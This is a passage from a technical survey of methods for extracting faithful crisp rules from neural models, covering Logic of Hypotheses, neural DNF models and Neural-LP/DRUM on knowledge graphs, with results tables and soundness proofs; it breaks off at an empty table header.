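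The formula (A OR B) AND NOT B is true only if A is true and B is false. If A starts at 0.2 and B at 0.4, the OR gives 0.4 and NOT B gives 0.6. The OR is the smaller value and it comes from B, so training raises B. Once B passes 0.5, NOT B becomes the smaller value and training lowers B again. B goes back and forth across 0.5 indefinitely, while A, the variable that needs to change, never receives a gradient.

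The *Gödel trick* adds fresh random noise to the learned numbers on every training pass. If the noise puts A at 0.48 and B at 0.40, the OR takes its value from A and the gradient raises A instead.

Bizzaro and Daniele draw the noise from a Gumbel distribution when the choice is between candidates. A candidate's probability of getting the weight above 0.5 then equals its softmax share. With noise of scale 1, the footpath learner would use "slippery if ice" on 45% of its training passes and one of the other two rules on the rest. Each pass gives the yes-or-no answers of one crisp rule instead of a blend. After training, they switch off the noise and keep the candidate with the largest learned number.

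Daniele and van Krieken tested the trick on satisfiability problems, where the formula is given and the learner searches for truth values that satisfy it. On one family of random problems, runs with plain minimum and maximum succeeded 0.9% of the time, and runs with product logic 2.9%. With the trick, runs succeeded 25.0% of the time using logistic noise and 74.5% using uniform noise. Even with uniform noise, it solved no problems in two of the eleven families. They acknowledge that the trick can still get stuck and lacks the deductive abilities of modern solvers.

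### Scores of the learned rules

Bizzaro and Daniele tested their rule learner on 12 public datasets against the Multi-Layer Logical Perceptron (MLLP), which uses product logic, and against the crisp rules extracted from MLLP. Each score is the mean macro F1 over ten training runs. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Classes | MLLP, soft | MLLP, crisp rules | Logic of Hypotheses |
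|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Banknote | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Blogger | 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Magic04 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Connect-4 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Wine | 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Nursery | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
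| Chess | 18 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Letter recognition | 26 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mean | | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Discretizing MLLP lowered its score by 0.03 on average and by 0.09 on chess, although on bank marketing the crisp rules scored higher than the soft model. On the seven two-class datasets, where the theorem applies directly, Logic of Hypotheses averaged 0.88, the same as the soft MLLP, while MLLP's crisp rules averaged 0.86. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Logic of Hypotheses fell behind on chess and letter recognition, and Bizzaro and Daniele suspect the cause is their way of handling many classes. An ordinary neural network, which yields no rules, had the highest overall mean, 0.89.

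The two-class results show little sign that minimum and maximum hurt training, so the noise may be compensating for most of the harm. Results on a synthetic wildfire task also suggest this. Bizzaro and Daniele adapted ∂ILP to choose among the same candidate rules with product logic, and the adapted version learned less well than their own system whenever part of the rule was unknown.

They also built a version of tic-tac-toe in which each cell of the board is an image of a handwritten digit. The model had to learn to read the images and to recognize a win for X, with only the outcome of each game as a label. They scored each trained model on the images. They then named the image network's outputs "X", "O" or "blank" according to which digits activated them, and scored the extracted formula separately. The figures are means over 30 runs:

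| Model | Score on images | Score of the extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of Hypotheses, OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Logic of Hypotheses, AND of ORs | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MLLP's crisp rules, OR of ANDs | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| MLLP's crisp rules, AND of ORs | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The logic gate network's soft score did not indicate how poorly the network would perform after discretization. The discrete version did about as badly as always predicting the more common outcome, which scores 0.39. In four runs, the OR-of-ANDs version of Logic of Hypotheses produced a completely correct formula.

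The two scores for Logic of Hypotheses differ even though its extraction is lossless, probably because the formula was scored on the true contents of the cells, without the image network's errors. The theorem guarantees that the formula and the soft model agree when the formula receives the network's rounded outputs. If the network mistakes an O for an X, both then make the same mistake, but a person who applies the formula to the actual board may get a different answer.

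## Reading weighted nodes as ANDs and ORs: neural DNF models

Logic of Hypotheses avoids discretization errors by computing everything with minimum and maximum. Neural DNF models instead use ordinary neurons, with a constraint that pushes each one towards acting as an AND or an OR. A neuron passes gradient to all its inputs, which helps training. However, it can end up computing a function that is neither an AND nor an OR, and rounding its weights then changes its outputs.

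A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, such as "ice, or rain and leaves". The network in *pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) has the same shape, with a layer of AND nodes feeding a layer of OR nodes.

### A neuron whose weights set its bias

Truth values here run from −1 for false to 1 for true, so NOT is a change of sign. A node with inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ computes

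y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. An output above zero counts as true. The node negates inputs with negative weights and ignores inputs with zero weight. The weights determine the bias β, whereas training would adjust it freely in an ordinary neuron. The node behaves roughly as an AND when δ is 1 and as an OR when δ is −1.

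This bias gives an AND when all n inputs to a node have the same weight w. The weighted sum is nw if every input is true and (n − 2)w if one is false. A bias of w − nw turns these sums into w and −w, so the node is true only when every input is true. Trained weights are rarely equal, so Cingillioglu and Russo replace the first w in the bias with the largest weight, but the node is then no longer certain to be an AND.

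An input is *mismatched* if it is false and has a positive weight, or true and has a negative one. With δ at 1 and inputs of exactly −1 or 1, the sum inside tanh is the size of the largest weight minus twice the total size of the mismatched weights. An AND node is therefore true when its mismatched weights total less than half of the largest weight. If every nonzero weight is at least half the largest, any mismatch keeps the node from being true, so the node is a strict AND. An OR node is true when its matching weights total more than half of the largest.

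Take an AND node with weights 5, 2 and 2. Its bias is 5 − 9 = −4, and half of its largest weight is 2.5, so it can tolerate one mismatched 2 but not two. Bold type marks the answers that differ from the node's:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 4 | Node | x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ | x₁ alone | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 5 | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | 1 | true | **false** | true | true |
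| true | false | true | 1 | true | **false** | true | **false** |
| true | false | false | −3 | false | false | **true** | false |
| false | any | any | −5 or lower | false | false | false | false |

The node computes x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), which no single AND can match. The node is true on three of the eight inputs, but an AND of one, two or three conditions is true on four, two or one, respectively. Keeping all three conditions gives the wrong answer on two inputs, and keeping only x₁ gives the wrong answer on one. The rule x₁ AND x₂ is also wrong on one input, and a threshold couldn't select it because x₂ and x₃ have the same weight. An OR node with the same weights would compute x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃).

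With soft inputs, the node also has the rounding problem of fuzzy logics. When both weights are 1, the sum inside tanh is the Łukasiewicz formula a + b − 1, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and without the cut-off at zero. The node therefore also makes 0.7 AND 0.7 false, with inputs measured from 0 to 1. Unlike Łukasiewicz logic, it always lets some gradient through, because tanh never becomes completely flat.

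Training starts with δ near zero (0.1 or 0.01) and gradually raises its absolute value to 1, because models may fail to learn any rules if the constraint is at full strength from the start. The node with weights 5, 2 and 2 computes just x₁ until δ passes 0.25, after which its output also depends on the other inputs.

Raising δ can itself reduce performance. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, trained a neural DNF model to recognize 22 kinds of anomaly in space shuttle reports. Its macro F1 reached about 0.45 while δ was small, close to the 0.545 of an ordinary network, but dropped once δ passed 0.5 and never recovered. The finished soft model scored 0.094, and so did the crisp rules extracted from it. Comparing the finished model with its rules therefore shows no loss, even though the constraint that makes the rules readable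 had already removed most of the score.

### From weights to an answer set program

After training, Baugh and colleagues extract rules in four steps:

1. *Prune.* Set a weight to zero, and leave it there if the model's score falls by no more than a small allowance. Go through all the weights in this way.
2. *Fine-tune.* Train the remaining weights again, so that they can adjust to the loss of the others.
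3. *Threshold.* Choose a cut-off τ. Set every weight whose size is τ or less to 0, and every other weight to 6 or −6, depending on its sign. Try many values of τ and keep the one that scores best on validation data.
4. *Extract.* Write each node as rules. An AND node with weights 6, 0, 0 and −6 becomes "c if a₁ and not a₄", and each input of an OR node becomes a separate rule.

The number 6 is large enough for tanh to return almost exactly 1. The last step produces an *answer set program*, a set of if-then rules that may contain "not" and that a solver can run. Cingillioglu and Russo's original procedure had no fine-tuning, but it pruned again after thresholding.

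The program produced in step 4 gives the same true-or-false answers as the network on every crisp input. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) prove this in *Neural DNF-MT* for networks whose weights are all 0, 6 or −6. Any disagreement between the trained model and the rules must therefore come from the earlier steps.

Cingillioglu and Russo give the accuracy after each step for one model trained on images of simple shapes to tell whether an object lies between two identical ones. The trained model scored 99.6%. Pruning reduced this to 99.1%, thresholding to 94.2%, and the second pruning to 93.8%. They report that thresholding often causes the largest drop, because it can turn a small weight into a large one.

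Thresholding can also delete small weights that matter together. After the first pruning, the final OR node in this model had one weight of 7.45 and four others between 1.46 and 1.75 in size. On crisp inputs, any three of those four could make the node true without the large one, but two could not. Thresholding kept only the large weight, so the node could no longer become true without it. This may explain part of the drop, although thresholding also changed the AND nodes, and the model's random choice of objects makes the accuracies vary slightly.

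Discretization can reduce accuracy very little when the inputs are already crisp. At the hardest level of a task about finding patterns in small graphs, where the true rules had about 50 conditions each, it lowered median accuracy from 100% to 99%. Cingillioglu and Russo then randomly flipped some of the input values in the training data. With 15% flipped, discretization raised median accuracy at this level from 97.9% to 99.2%, probably because a clean validation set helped to remove weights that had fitted the noise. With 30% flipped, it lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 74.3%.

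The results were much less reliable on images, where the model has to learn conditions from the pixels as well as the rules that combine them. One version, trained on a mixture of four yes-or-no tasks, had a median accuracy of 99% on new shapes whether it had 1,000 or 5,000 training images. Its crisp rules scored 55% with 1,000 images, not much better than guessing, and 92% with 5,000.

### Exactly one class

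Classifying a bird by species requires exactly one answer, but an OR node for each species doesn't guarantee this. An ordinary classifier only needs the right class to have the largest output. Suppose the sums for three classes are −2, 1.5 and 3, and the third class is correct. Softmax gives it a share of 81%, so the loss is already low. But if the sums are read as truth values, the second and third classes are both true.

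*Neural DNF-EO* (for "exactly one") adds a fixed layer during training that makes a class true only if every other class is false. If two OR nodes are true at once, no class is true, so the loss trains the model to make only one of them true. The layer isn't needed after training, so Baugh and colleagues remove it and extract rules from the rest of the model.

They tested this on a collection of bird descriptions with up to 200 species. The scores are Jaccard indices, which are 1 for naming only the right species, and 0.5 for naming the right one and one wrong one:

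| Species | Trained | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Thresholded | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The perfect scores before extraction are weak evidence of learning, because Baugh and colleagues cleaned the data by giving all birds of a species the same description, so the test birds repeat descriptions from the training set. The test still measures the effect of discretization clearly, since there is no other source of error. Thresholding causes nearly all of the loss. Fine-tuning helped with 100 species and hurt slightly with 50 and 200.

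FastLAS, a program that searches for crisp rules directly, found perfect ones for every set of up to 100 species, so crisp rules are strong enough for the task at those sizes. It ran out of memory at 200. Baugh and colleagues blame the loss on the thresholding step, which they think cannot keep so many classes mutually exclusive. One cut-off has to suit every node, and a single extra true class makes an answer wrong.

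On the shuttle reports, where several labels can be true at once, thresholding changed macro F1 by at most 0.015. But with 15 kinds of anomaly, the earlier steps of pruning and fine-tuning had already reduced the score from 0.177 to 0.100.

### Splitting a node into several ANDs

The function x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) is easy to write as two crisp rules, one for "x₁ AND x₂" and one for "x₁ AND x₃". Thresholding can't find them because it turns each node into a single AND. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, call such a node *entangled* and split it into as many ANDs as it needs:

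1. Find the largest weight and halve it. For weights 5, 2 and 2, the half is 2.5.
2. Put every condition whose weight is at least this large into all the new rules. Here that is x₁.
3. Among the other conditions, find the sets that the node can do without, which are those whose weights add up to less than the half. Keep only the sets that cannot grow any further. Here they are {x₂} and {x₃}, because the two together weigh 4.
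4. For each of these sets, write an AND of all the conditions outside it. Leaving out x₂ gives "x₁ AND x₃", and leaving out x₃ gives "x₁ AND x₂".
5. Connect each new AND to the OR node with the weight that the original node had.
6. Threshold the OR layer as before.

They prove that joining the new ANDs with OR has the same output as the original node on every crisp input. If the OR node uses the negation of an AND node, the method instead writes rules for when the AND node is false. In the example, these would be "NOT x₁" and "NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃".

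Baugh and colleagues give an example of a node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The best single AND keeps all five conditions and is true on one of the 32 possible inputs, but the node is true on four. The node requires the first and last conditions and any two of the three in the middle, so expressing it exactly takes three rules of four conditions each. The researchers often found such nodes in trained models, even with a training penalty that pushes every weight towards 0, 6 or −6.

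They compared the two methods on ten datasets. Monk's problems are artificial logic puzzles, and the four gene networks come with known crisp rules for how each gene switches on or off. The figures show how much F1 fell from the trained model to the crisp version:

| Dataset | Lost by thresholding | Lost by disentangling |
|---|---|---|
| Monk's problems | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.050 | 0.003 |
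| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Car evaluation | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Forest cover type | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Genes, *Arabidopsis* | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Genes, budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Genes, fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Genes, mammalian cell cycle | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Mean | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Entangled nodes therefore seem to cause most of the loss in these models. Two rows are uncertain, because F1 scores elsewhere in the paper imply different losses. There, the breast cancer rules scored 0.047 higher than the soft model, and the forest rules scored 0.036 lower.

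Forest cover is the only dataset where disentangling did worse. Its conditions come from a neural network, so the AND nodes receive soft inputs and the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the breast cancer and diabetes models, whose conditions are soft versions of comparisons such as "this measurement is above 58.7". Perhaps for this reason, diabetes improved the least from disentangling among the other datasets.

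The OR layer adds further error, even when the model's inputs are crisp. In one example, an OR node has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 on two AND nodes, which output −0.52 (false) and 0.54 (true). With these soft values, the OR node outputs 0.17, which counts as true. If the AND nodes output exactly −1 and 1, it outputs −0.70, which counts as false. The OR node's result depends on the difference between "false" and "very false", which crisp rules can't express. Baugh and colleagues tried splitting the OR nodes too, but this worked worse than thresholding them.

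Splitting makes individual rules shorter but increases their number. For weights 5, 2 and 2, one rule of three conditions becomes two rules of two conditions each. The mushroom programs still had fewer than four rules on average. The budding yeast programs averaged 48 rules of about three conditions each. Decision trees for the same data were far larger, with about 1,500 branches and 11 conditions per branch. The paper doesn't compare the length of its programs with that of thresholded ones.

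Many of the yeast rules are separate cases of a broader statement. For one gene, five rules of four conditions each amount to "at least four of these five conditions hold". The list for another gene includes nearly every way of choosing four conditions out of six. The number of rules can grow very quickly. For example, a node with one weight of 10 and ten weights of 1 requires the first condition and any six of the other ten, which takes 210 rules to write out. In the worst case, disentangling time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a node, so pruning first matters more here than it does for thresholding.

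Towell and Shavlik met the same problem in 1993, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. They turned experts' approximate rules into a neural network and trained it on examples, then set out to extract improved rules. Earlier methods searched for subsets of inputs that were enough to activate a neuron, and could produce a huge number of rules. Towell and Shavlik instead grouped inputs with similar weights, set each weight to its group's average, removed groups that made no difference and retrained the biases. They could then write a neuron as an *M-of-N* rule, which holds if at least M of its N conditions hold. In this notation, the node with weights 5, 2 and 2 is "x₁ and at least 1 of x₂ and x₃", and one rule replaces the 210. The reader has to count conditions, but the rules no longer get longer as the number of combinations grows. On problems about recognizing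 sites in DNA, the extracted rules came close to the accuracy of the networks.

### Policies, and cases where no crisp rule fits

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Neural DNF-MT*, a version of the model for learning policies, applies a softmax to the OR layer to get these probabilities.

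Sometimes the best policy has to be random. Baugh and colleagues use a corridor of four squares with the goal at the far right. On the second square, the controls are reversed, so "left" moves the agent right. The agent sees only the walls next to it, and the second and third squares look the same. If its rule for those squares is always "right", it goes back and forth between the first two squares, and if the rule is always "left", between the second and third. An agent following a crisp rule based on what it sees can therefore never reach the goal. The trained model chose "left" with probability 0.58 and "right" with probability 0.42.

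For such cases, Baugh and colleagues discretize only the AND layer and write the policy in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language. Each rule has crisp conditions but lists a probability for each action, as in "if there is no wall on either side, go left with 0.581 and right with 0.419". When the best policy isn't random, they threshold both layers and extract an answer set program.

Keeping the probabilities doesn't remove the loss, because the AND layer can still change. In a simplified game of blackjack, the trained model lost 0.068 per hand on average when it chose actions at random according to its probabilities. After extraction, the loss was 0.099 per hand, and the share of hands won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. Baugh and colleagues also compared the most probable action in each situation with a reference strategy from a textbook. The trained model differed from it in 20% of situations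 and the extracted policy in 28%. They traced the change to thresholding. (Running ProbLog was too slow, so they measured the discretized network, whose probabilities matched the program's to three decimal places.)

In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a hotel, the average loss was concentrated in a few places. Even when the discretized models always took their most probable action, they failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. As in Bewley's driving experiments, a small change in one situation can have large consequences, and here it can trap the agent. (Soft decision-tree policies have a similar problem, which some training methods address by using the crisp tree during training.)

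Crisp policies did better in a corridor with three doors, where the agent must turn, open the doors and walk through. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a soft model that finished in time, and 25 of those gave an answer set program that reached the end in the fewest possible steps. Penalties during training had pushed the output of each AND node towards −1 or 1 and the OR nodes towards a single true action. Baugh and colleagues note that these penalties also make training less likely to find a good solution.

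In the one run that failed at thresholding, the node for the third action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three AND nodes. In one situation, only the AND node with weight 0.76 was true, and that weight was too small to trigger the action. Thresholding at zero gave all three the same weight, so any one of them could trigger the action. The program then chose two actions at once.

A crisp policy can be translated back into the network exactly, so a user can edit the policy and reload it. Baugh and colleagues tested this with two changed versions of the corridor task. In one, the agent had to press a switch at the goal instead of walking onto it. In the other, it had to press the switch while standing there. After they edited the policy by hand for each version, the resulting networks reached the goal in the fewest possible steps without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the original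 task failed on both versions.

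## Models that count matches: Neural-LP and DRUM on knowledge graphs

Neural-LP and DRUM learn rules for knowledge graphs. They count the different ways a rule's conditions match the data, whereas an M-of-N rule counts how many of its conditions hold. Datalog rules cannot count these matches.

### How Neural-LP scores a fact

Suppose a knowledge graph records which cities a company has offices in and which country each city belongs to. A rule can then fill in a missing fact:

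office_in_country(X, Z) ← office_in_city(X, Y), city_in_country(Y, Z)

This is a *chain rule*, because its conditions form a path from X to Z. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which weights all chain rules up to a chosen length.

Neural-LP calculates a rule's weight from its steps instead of storing a separate weight for each rule. At each step of the path, one softmax assigns shares to the relations, and another assigns shares to the earlier steps that the path could continue from, which allows shorter rules. The rule's weight is the product of the shares along its path. If office_in_city has a share of 0.8, city_in_country has 0.7, and the choices that make the path two steps long have a combined share of 0.9, the rule that chains the two relations has a weight of about 0.5. The weights of all the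 rules for one target relation add up to one.

Each match adds the rule's weight to the score of the fact:

score(a, b) = Σᵣ wᵣ × nᵣ(a, b)

Here wᵣ is the weight of rule r, and nᵣ(a, b) is the number of paths from a to b that match it. The model predicts the fact if the score is above a threshold β. Suppose β is 0.75 and only the office rule matches. A company with offices in one American city scores 0.5, so the model doesn't predict that it has an office in the United States. If the company has offices in two American cities, it scores 1.0 and the model makes the prediction.

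Neural-LP computes a fact's score by multiplying matrices, and Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) point out in *DRUM* that such a product counts paths. A rule therefore counts once for each path that matches it, whether or not this was intended. Yang and colleagues instead describe the score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply the fact, which would count each rule once.

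To extract rules, one multiplies out the shares and lists each rule with its weight. Tena Cucala and colleagues analyse a version that keeps only rules whose weight is above a second threshold, γ. Yang and colleagues kept the softmax for predictions, with no argmax selection, because they saw Neural-LP as learning a distribution over rules, not an approximation to one particular rule. They also divided each printed weight by the largest weight for the same relation, so a rule listed at 1.00 may have a small original weight that is far below β by itself.

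### When the extracted rules are sound

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound if γ is at least β. They assume that β and all the weights are nonnegative, as softmax weights always are. The model and the rules each make a single pass over the given facts.

1. Suppose an extracted rule derives a fact. The rule's weight is then above γ, and so above β, and its conditions match the data at least once.
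2. That match alone adds the rule's weight to the model's score for the fact.
3. Nothing else can lower the score, because no weight is negative.
4. The score is therefore above β, and the model predicts the fact too.

If γ is below β, the rules can be unsound. Suppose a model has a single rule with a weight of 0.5, and β is 0.5. One match gives a fact a score of exactly 0.5, which is not above β, so the model does not predict the fact. With γ at 0.4, extraction keeps the rule, and the rule derives the fact.

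Sound rules can still miss some of the model's predictions, because a score can pass β even if no single rule has a weight above β. This can happen when one rule matches several times, as in the office example, or when several rules each match once, as when Ann and Bob shared both a street and a school. Extraction can also miss a rule that Neural-LP builds in more than one way. A rule with one condition can use the first, second or third step of the model. If each of these versions has a weight of 0.3, the model gives the rule a total weight of 0.9, but extraction checks each version separately and drops all three when γ is 0.5. Adding up the weights before checking them would recover the rule, and the soundness proof would still hold.

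### Why some models have no faithful Datalog program

Better extraction cannot solve the problem of repeated matches. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove this with a one-rule model that derives S(X, Z) from R(X, Y) and R(Y, Z). The rule has a weight of 0.5, and β is 0.75.

| Dataset | Paths from a to d | Score of S(a, d) | Does the model predict S(a, d)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: R(a, b), R(b, d) | 1 | 0.5 | no |
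| 2: the same facts, plus R(a, c), R(c, d) | 2 | 1.0 | yes |

Suppose some Datalog program were faithful to this model. We can assume the program doesn't mention c, since we could replace c with any name the program doesn't use.

1. The program must derive S(a, d) from dataset 2, because the model predicts it there.
2. Now replace c with b everywhere in dataset 2. R(a, c) becomes R(a, b), and R(c, d) becomes R(b, d). Both facts are already in the dataset, so the result is dataset 1.
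3. The derivation still works after the replacement. A Datalog rule asks only whether certain facts are present, and it has no way to require that two objects be different.
4. The program therefore also derives S(a, d) from dataset 1, where the model does not predict it. This contradicts the assumption that the program is faithful.

The proof covers every Datalog program, including those with rules that are not chains. The theorem establishes only that such models exist, but the argument extends to most trained models because it requires only a chain of two or more conditions whose total weight is above zero but no higher than β. One copy of that path is too few to produce a prediction, but enough copies together produce one. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so practically every trained Neural-LP model has such a chain.

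### What happens at a threshold of zero

Setting γ to zero makes the extracted rules complete. If the model predicts a fact, its score is above β and therefore above zero, so at least one rule with a positive weight must match. Extraction at γ = 0 keeps that rule, which derives the fact.

With softmax weights, however, this keeps every possible chain rule, so the program would be the same whatever the model had learned. The smallest benchmark that Tena Cucala and colleagues took from the knowledge graph FB15K-237 has 180 relations. With up to three conditions per rule, that allows about 5.9 million rules for each target relation, or just over a billion in total. Together, these rules derive all 180 relations between any two entities connected by a path of up to three steps.

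Raising γ slightly above zero doesn't help in general. A rule with two conditions and a weight of 0.001 passes a β of 0.75 once it has 751 matches. If a dataset contained only those matches, no other chain rule would derive the fact, so dropping the rule would make the program incomplete.

### DRUM and its sub-models

Neural-LP also has trouble learning two rules without giving weight to mixtures of them. Suppose it should learn two ways of being an aunt, "wife of an uncle" and "sister of a mother". It splits the first step's weight equally between *wife* and *sister*, and the second step's equally between *uncle* and *mother*. All four combinations then have the same weight, including "wife of a mother" and "sister of an uncle", even though an uncle's sister may be the child's own mother.

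Sadeghian and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the weights are simple products of this kind. If two rules of the maximum length have no conditions in common, some rules that mix their conditions must have weights at least as large as the smaller of the two original weights. DRUM therefore adds up several sub-models, each with its own shares. With enough sub-models, it can represent any set of weighted rules without adding unwanted ones. It can also follow a relation backwards, for example from a child to a parent.

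Sadeghian and colleagues compared the rules by asking two computer science students to go through each system's list in order and mark the first rule that seemed wrong. For *sister*, the students accepted the first 3 of Neural-LP's rules and the first 10 of DRUM's. For *father* they accepted 2 and 5, and for *uncle* they accepted 6 from each. This tests whether the rules are true of families, not whether they describe the model. If a model gives weight to "wife of a mother", removing that rule makes the list more sensible but can make it describe the model less accurately.

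DRUM still counts paths. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) also proves for DRUM that extraction is sound when γ is at least β, and that some models have no faithful Datalog program.

### How many predictions the rules recover

Tena Cucala and colleagues measured how many of Neural-LP's predictions the extracted rules miss in practice, which the theorems don't establish. They used 12 benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237 and NELL-995, which contain general facts, and WN18RR, which contains relations between words. They trained models with up to three conditions per rule and extracted rules with γ equal to β, which gives the largest program that the soundness theorem covers. They then applied the model and the rules to the same incomplete test graph and counted the facts each produced. Because the rules were sound, the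 model also predicted every fact they derived, so dividing the rules' count by the model's gives the share of predictions that the rules recovered.

The rules often recovered less than 3% of the model's predictions on the FB15K-237 and NELL-995 benchmarks, and typically between 5% and 30% on WN18RR. Lower values of the threshold γ gave better results, because the number of extracted rules drops quickly once γ reaches 0.01. The weight of a three-condition rule is a product of seven shares, and Tena Cucala and colleagues note that this weight is only about 0.008 when each share is 0.5. The weights for a relation also add up to one, so fewer than 100 of them can be above 0.01. Most predictions must therefore depend on many small contributions.

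Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement for DRUM with up to two conditions per rule and thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. The rules recovered less than 7% of the predictions on all 12 benchmarks at every threshold. With DRUM, lowering the threshold did not consistently recover more predictions. Both groups conclude that the extracted rules are not enough to explain the models' predictions.

Fidelity measured over all possible facts can be high even when the rules recover few of the model's predictions. A graph with 1,000 entities and 10 relations has 10 million possible facts. Suppose the model predicts 10,000 of them and sound rules recover only 300. The model and the rules disagree on 9,700 facts, about 0.1% of the total, so fidelity is 99.9%. Nearly all of that agreement is on facts that neither predicts. For knowledge graphs, the share of predictions recovered, 3% in this example, is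 therefore much more informative.

### Rules that can count

One solution is to extend the rule language so that rules can count too. Wang and colleagues do this by allowing conditions that require two objects to be different. They give the example of a DRUM model that predicts a diagnosis from contact with other patients, using a rule with a weight of 1 and a β of 1.5. One contact isn't enough, so the model predicts flu for Alice only if she has been in contact with at least two people who have flu. The extracted rule is

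diagnose(X, D) ← contact(X, Y), diagnose(Y, D), contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, D), Y ≠ Z

The inequality Y ≠ Z prevents the rule from using the same patient twice, as long as different names always refer to different people. The renaming argument also no longer applies, because merging the two patients into one makes the inequality false.

Wang and colleagues call such rules *multipath rules*. A multipath rule can combine several chains and set a minimum number of matches for each. The rules need to count only up to a point, even though a dataset can contain any number of matches. A chain with weight w passes β by itself once it has ⌊β/w⌋ + 1 matches (β/w rounded down, plus one), and further matches make no difference. If w is 0.3 and β is 1, that takes four matches. The number of combinations is therefore finite, so the extraction algorithm can check them all and keep each one whose weights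 total more than β. The resulting program is faithful to the original DRUM model, with no change to how DRUM is trained.

The number of combinations makes this impractical. The smallest WN18RR benchmark has nine relations, which allow 342 chains of one or two conditions if each relation can run in either direction. Even if the algorithm considered only whether each chain matches, there would be 2³⁴² combinations, a number with more than 100 digits. Wang and colleagues did not run the full algorithm in their experiments, and they acknowledge that its rules can be hard to interpret because they have so many conditions.

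They also offer a version for one fixed dataset. For each fact the model predicts on that dataset, it finds all the short paths between the fact's two entities and writes a multipath rule with the required number of matches. The resulting rules are sound on every dataset, but complete only on the one used to extract them. If the data change, the model may make predictions that the rules don't cover, so one has to run the extraction again.

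This version finished in under three minutes on every benchmark. It was slowest on the smallest NELL-995 benchmark, at about 170 seconds, because a few entities there have so many links that the dataset contains up to 1.5 million short paths. The rules can still be long, since each one lists every kind of path behind a prediction.

### Models that cannot count

The alternative is to keep ordinary Datalog rules and stop the model from counting. Tena Cucala and colleagues replace every sum in Neural-LP with a maximum and call the result max-Neural-LP. A fact's score is the largest weight among the rules that match it at least once, so the model predicts the fact exactly when some rule with a weight above β matches. Extraction with γ equal to β keeps exactly the rules above that threshold, so the extracted program is always faithful. As with Logic of Hypotheses, extraction loses nothing because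 the model can no longer combine weak evidence. For example, it cannot learn to require offices in two cities.

The restriction did little harm to Neural-LP. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than the original on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and only 0.2 points lower on the other. Training also took about as long, although a maximum passes gradient to only one of its inputs. But both versions had low F1 scores, below 20% on every WN18RR benchmark.

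Faithful programs can still be too long to read. The threshold β that worked best for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001. The weights for a relation add up to one, so almost 100,000 of them could be above that threshold.

Wang and colleagues restrict DRUM in two ways:

- *SMDRUM* takes a maximum within each sub-model and adds up the results. It can't count repeated matches, but it can combine evidence from different sub-models, for example by predicting flu when a patient has both a fever and a contact with flu.
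- *MMDRUM* takes a maximum across the sub-models as well, so each prediction depends on a single chain rule. It can't learn that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and also live there, because that rule needs two separate paths between the person and the country.

SMDRUM and MMDRUM both have faithful Datalog programs, but extraction is practical only for MMDRUM. Its algorithm builds each rule one condition at a time and stops when the weight drops to the threshold, since further conditions can only lower it. Wang and colleagues timed this at extraction thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, and it took less than ten seconds on each of the 12 benchmarks. For SMDRUM, the algorithm must consider combinations of chains from different sub-models. On the smallest FB15K-237 benchmark, with three sub-models and up to three conditions per chain, it had not finished after three hours.

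The table gives F1 scores in percent for models with three sub-models and up to two conditions per chain. V1 to V4 are the four benchmarks from each knowledge graph, and Family is the dataset of kinship terms also used to test GLIDR.

| Benchmark | MMDRUM | SMDRUM | DRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
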